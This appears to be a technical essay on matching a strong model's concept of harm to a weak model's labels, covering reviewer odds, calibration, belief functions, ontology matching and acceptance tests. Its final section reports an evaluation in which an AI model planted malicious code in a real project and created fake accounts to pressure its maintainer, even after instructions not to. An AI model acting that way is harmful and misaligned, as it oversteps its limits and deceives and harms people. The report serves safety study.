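Suppose that "A or B" and "A or C" start with even odds, and that a reviewer judges requests correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The two candidates disagree about each of the 130 requests in B and C, so every review of one of these requests is a vote for one candidate or the other. The reviewer is four times as likely to vote for the right candidate as for the wrong one (0.8 against 0.2), so each vote multiplies the odds in favor of the candidate it supports by four. A net lead of three votes gives odds of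 64 to 1, and a lead of four gives 256 to 1, so passing 99 to 1 takes a lead of four. If the odds had started at 10 to 1 against the intended concept, it would have needed a lead of five.

Because some votes cancel out, reaching a net lead of four takes 6.6 reviews on average. This assumes the developer sends the reviewer only requests from B and C. If the developer picks requests at random from all 1,000, only 13% of the reviews count as votes, and the average rises to about 51 reviews.

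The calculation goes badly wrong if the reviewer, like the weak model, misses the harm in group C. Suppose the reviewer is still right about 80% of group B but calls every request in C harmless. Calling a request in B harmless counts as a vote for the intended concept, but calling a request in C harmless counts as a vote for "sounds dangerous". Across all 130 requests, the expected result is 72 votes for the intended concept and 58 against it. A developer who draws from these requests at random and stops at a net lead of four will be more than 99% certain of the choice, but will pick the wrong candidate about 30% of the time. If the reviewed requests all come from C, the developer will calculate odds of 256 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate after four votes.

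Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would only make the developer more confident. Counting the votes for each group separately helps. Votes on group B would then favour the intended concept, while votes on group C would favour "sounds dangerous". A developer who had kept "A" as a candidate would notice that it fits both sets of votes. Choosing "A" would still let all 40 requests in group C through, and the developer couldn't tell from the votes whether those requests are harmless or the reviewer is blind to the harm.

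Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest accounting for what the evaluator believed. They describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on video and approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, though it was only in front of the ball. If we know what those people believed, we can treat their approval as approval of *holding the ball* and reward that.

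Lang and Forré's theory treats an evaluation as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present, and the aim is to find the weights. For harm, two such features could be alarming language and real help. Suppose the evaluator believes that the requests in A and B have both features and those in C and D have neither. From the evaluations, we can then learn only the sum of the two weights, which fits "sounds dangerous" as well as it fits the intended concept. One request that the evaluator recognises as alarming but useless, such as the question about killing a Python process, is enough to tell the two concepts apart. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs linearly cover all the combinations of features that can occur. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to understand group C, but the developer has to know what the evaluator believes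 about each request. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify such beliefs exactly, and propose using large general-purpose models to approximate them.

Christiano and colleagues consider getting labels from someone who knows more than an observer could. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. For group C, a developer could ask a chemist to write innocent-looking questions whose answers would help a poisoner, mixed with similar questions whose answers would not. The chemist labels each question by its purpose, so innocent wording doesn't lead to a wrong label. These labels cover only the tricks that chemists can think of, and Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could learn to recognise all of those and still miss one that no person would understand.

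## How much confidence a match deserves

A developer who has picked a candidate still has to decide how far to trust it. The number that a matching tool reports as its confidence can mean very different things. It may be an overlap score, the probability that the match is right, or the similarity score that the tool computed from names, descriptions or activations to rank the candidates.

### High overlap, low probability

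On the obvious requests in groups A and D, all four candidates that include group A have an overlap score of 0.92. At most one of them can be the intended concept, so their probabilities of being the intended concept average at most 25%. More labels on obvious requests would make the 0.92 estimate more precise but would not raise that limit.

Too much overlap can count against a candidate. "Sounds dangerous" has the highest overlap score on all 1,000 requests, but it matches more of the weak model's labels than the intended concept could. A developer who knows how often the weak model is right would therefore give "sounds dangerous" a probability close to zero of being the intended concept.

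We can treat a similarity score as a probability only after checking it against known answers. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) did this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* for RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained to decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. If its scores are calibrated, then 50% to 60% of the pairs scored between 0.5 and 0.6, for example, should match. The scores were off by only 0.004 to 0.055 on average, depending on the dataset, but by 0.93 in the worst band of scores on a dataset of products. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the average hardly reflects the doubtful pairs in between, and the worst band may have contained only a few pairs. A standard correction reduced the average error by up to 24% but left the worst band off by 0.85.

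Newer tools compute more scores but have the same problem. *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) combines the similarity of two concepts' descriptions with a language model's score for whether the concepts are equivalent. *KROMA* (2025) accepts a language model's answer when its confidence reaches 8.5, a threshold based on a test against known answers. Such a threshold works on average over many matches similar to those in the test, but the developer of a harm filter has to judge a single match, probably a doubtful one.

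### Putting weight on a set of candidates

Even a real probability may not show how little evidence there is. Suppose three equally likely candidates remain: "sounds dangerous" (A or B), the intended concept (A or C) and group A alone. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time then judges a request from group B harmless. The probability of "sounds dangerous" falls to 11%, and the other two rise to 44% each. Those two are equal only because they were assumed equal at the start, since the reviewer's judgment doesn't help distinguish between them.

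Belief functions avoid this by putting weight on a *set* of candidates without dividing it among them. Essaid, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in Ontology Matching*, apply them to matches between one concept and several. The weights *m* add up to 1, and each set *X* has two scores:

*belief(X) = total weight on X and on the sets inside it*

*plausibility(X) = total weight on all sets that share a candidate with X*

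Belief is the support that *X* already has, and plausibility is the most it could have if all the undecided weight went its way.

To get the weights, suppose the reviewer knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise flips a coin, which makes 80% of the verdicts correct. The verdict on group B then puts 0.6 on the set containing the intended concept and A alone. The other 0.4 goes on the set of all three candidates, because a coin flip is no evidence for any of them. Now suppose another such reviewer judges a request from group C harmful. Only the intended concept fits that verdict, so it gets 0.6, and the set of all three again gets 0.4.

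Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their weights and giving each product to the candidates that both sets contain:

- If both reviewers knew the answer, the intended concept gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- If only the reviewer of group C knew, it gets another 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- If only the reviewer of group B knew, the intended concept and A alone jointly get 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- If both guessed, all three candidates jointly get 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

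| Candidate | Belief to plausibility after the review of B | After both reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Sounds dangerous" (A or B) | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.16 |
| Intended concept (A or C) | 0 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 |
| A alone | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.40 |

After one review, the range is 0 to 1 because nothing yet separates the intended concept from A alone. If the developer learns that the other reviewer can't recognise harm in group C, all the weight of that reviewer's verdict moves to the set of all three, and the results return to those in the middle column.

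The quality of the match depends on the method's weights and its list of candidates. Essaid and colleagues look for a match for "ConferenceMember" using three measures of name similarity, and use the scores directly as weights. One measure gives 0.687 to "Conference_fees", and the others give 0.516 and 0.625 to "Conference". Dempster's rule discards any weight that falls on contradictory combinations, here 56% of the total, and scales up the rest. "Conference" ends up with 0.59 and "Conference_fees" with 0.28, and the method returns both as a set. But a conference member is presumably a person, so neither is right. The three measures are also hardly independent, because they all compare spelling. A developer who uses belief functions to match a concept of harm should include "none of these" among the candidates and get the weights from reviewers' track records.

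### How reliable automatic matchers are

Automatic matchers are now very good at finding an equivalent concept when one exists, but much worse when the best match is a broader concept. AgentMap, a system of several language-model agents, looks for an equivalent and, if it finds none, for the closest broader concept. Song, Chen and colleagues tested it on four pairs of ontologies in July 2026 (*AgentMap*). To create cases without an equivalent, they deleted the equivalent from the target ontology, which made the concept directly above it the right answer.

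| Subject | Correct when an equivalent exists | Correct when only a broader concept exists |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body | 95.7% | 35.4% |
| Drugs | 98.1% | 37.8% |
| Diseases | 94.4% | 51.3% |
| Food | 75.3% | 17.4% |

The marking was strict, since a concept two levels up counted as wrong even though it is also broader. When the researchers told the system in advance to look for a broader concept, its accuracy rose only to about 40% for body parts and drugs, 56% for diseases and 28% for food. Most of the errors therefore came from choosing the wrong broader concept rather than failing to notice that one was needed. The system ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might do much better. Replacing it with open models of up to 72 billion parameters did not change the results much.

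These results matter for harm because a strong model that divides requests finely will have many concepts whose only counterpart in the weak model is broader. *Prompting is not all you need* (Macilenti, Stellato and Fiorelli, 2024) had already found the same weakness in simple prompting. A method that had worked well with GPT-4 on a public benchmark did much worse on two collections of 300 concepts, from the European Commission and the Italian Senate, and failed on matches between broader and narrower concepts. The correct matches in these collections had never been online, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised them, and many involved relationships more complicated than equivalence.

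Language models can still help check doubtful matches. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) used a language model to check only the matches that the matching tool LogMap classed as uncertain. Across nine tasks, this significantly improved on LogMap alone.

It is less clear whether that help extends to the hardest matches. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) tested two versions of an open Qwen model on matches from a British defence data standard to two other ontologies. In the defence standard, an "event" lasts for some time and has participants. In one of the others, an "event" is an instant with no participants, so the right counterpart is "activity". Both versions chose "event". They did well on easy pairs, such as "state" and "period of time", but failed where the ontologies really differed, and scored 6 and 7 out of 12. Twelve questions and one family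 of models are too few to estimate an error rate, but this is the same kind of mistake as the Sudan error, in which two tools relied on a shared name.

### An acceptance procedure

A developer can learn more by testing the match than by asking for a better score. The first step is to identify the cases on which the candidates differ. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) do this for law in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, matched the conditions across the trees, and used a logic solver to find every combination of conditions on which two trees gave different verdicts. The share of the trees that matched barely predicted how many such combinations the solver found (the rank correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship). Even among the quarter of pairs that matched best, only 42% always gave the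 same verdict.

For harm, the candidates differ on groups B and C, so the developer needs clean labels there. If those labels contradict the favoured candidate, its failure is easy to see. But comparing the candidates can't reveal a mistake they all share. Vernie and Grabmair, for example, found two trees that misread a rule about consumer contracts in the same way. Likewise, if every candidate treats group C as harmless, group C won't be among the cases where they differ.

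The developer should next test the candidate on requests with different authors, wording and subjects from those used to find it. The probes that Shah and colleagues trained did much worse on new data. The candidate could also fail on one group and still have high overall accuracy, since missing all of group C lowers accuracy by only 4 percentage points. The developer therefore needs a separate result for each group, with enough clean labels in each. If the candidate is right about all 59 requests in a random sample from a group, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 5%. Group C has only 40 requests in the constructed example, so getting all of them right would lower that limit only to about 7%.

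The strong model's concepts that have no counterpart in the weak model need their own check. An overlap score rules out group C because the weak model flags none of it. For each concept whose requests the weak model almost never flags, the developer can have an expert judge a few of those requests. This is much more efficient than sampling at random, which can easily miss a group as rare as C. The check has found a failure if the expert judges some of the requests harmful and the proposed match would let them through.

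Rovai's study shows that checking for contradictions is not enough to catch bad matches. Rovai treated all 13 of an expert's proposed matches between the defence standard and one of the other ontologies as equivalences. The combined ontology passed the usual consistency test, but 100 of the defence standard's concepts, including "witness" and "arresting officer", could no longer have any members. Defining "harmful" as "sounds dangerous" likewise produces no contradiction, but it makes every innocent-looking question that would help a poisoner harmless by definition, which an expert would notice at once.

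Weakening a bad match doesn't always repair it. One proposed match with the third ontology linked the defence standard's "entity" to "material entity". Together with the other matches, it left 101 concepts without possible members. Changing it from "equivalent" to "narrower" still left 100, while matching "entity" to "history" instead left none. Rovai had to supply "history" by hand because the automatic search only tried concepts above the original target. Similarly, weakening the claim about "sounds dangerous" won't bring group C into the filter, so the developer has to add a new candidate.

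The results of these tests lead to one of four decisions:

| Result | Decision | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate passes in every group | Accept | Use "A or C" after clean labels from both B and C support it |
| It passes in some groups, and nobody available can judge the rest | Accept for a limited domain | Use the filter on A, B and D, and hold requests in C for an expert |
| Competent reviewers disagree about what should count | Refine the specification | Decide whether instructions found in every library count as help |
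| No candidate passes, or the evidence is too weak | Abstain | Keep human review if nothing in the strong model separates C from D |

How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose letting a harmful request through is *k* times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and the developer must either accept the intended concept or block everything in A, B and C. Blocking everything means 90 needless refusals if the intended concept is right. Accepting the intended concept lets through 90 harmful requests if "sounds dangerous" is right after all. Both choices block group C, so it makes no difference. If *p* is the probability that the intended concept is right, accepting it is better only when

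*p > k / (k + 1)*

With *k* at 100, *p* has to be just over 99%. The two reviews in the earlier example left a range of 0.60 to 1, so the developer should collect more reviews before accepting the match.

A wrong acceptance can go unnoticed for a long time, because people who get dangerous help won't complain the way people whose harmless requests get blocked will. The developer should therefore keep sending experts a sample of the requests that the filter lets through. Limiting the domain fails when nothing reliably recognises the requests outside it. If the strong model can't separate C from D, requests from C will pass as ordinary ones.

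Sometimes the problem is the specification, and more labels can't fix it. In one of Vernie and Grabmair's cases, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Eight models' trees split evenly on whether EU law prohibits it. The European Commission, in its guidelines, and some civil-society groups disagree on the same question. A developer who finds such a split among careful reviewers needs someone with the authority to decide. If reviewers still split in the same place after examples are added to the specification, the refinement has failed. Abstaining has a drawback too, which developers can measure by counting the requests that people still have to review.

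### Judging and acting

A strong model may have the right concept of harm, apply it correctly when asked, and still do the harmful thing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

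Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the institute released in October. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

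After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The size of this gap depended partly on the question's wording, and the gap was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

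The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't know enough about its training to test this. They relied on the models' answers, actions and written reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether an internal representation of harm was active during the attacks. All the replays simulated cybersecurity tasks, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

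The gap matters less for a filter than for a model that acts on its own, because a separate program can read the strong model's judgement and block the request without the strong model having to act on it. If a model carries out long tasks, the developer also has to test what it does partway through them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran such a test with 100 other simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. In the remaining runs, the model mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm it would do.
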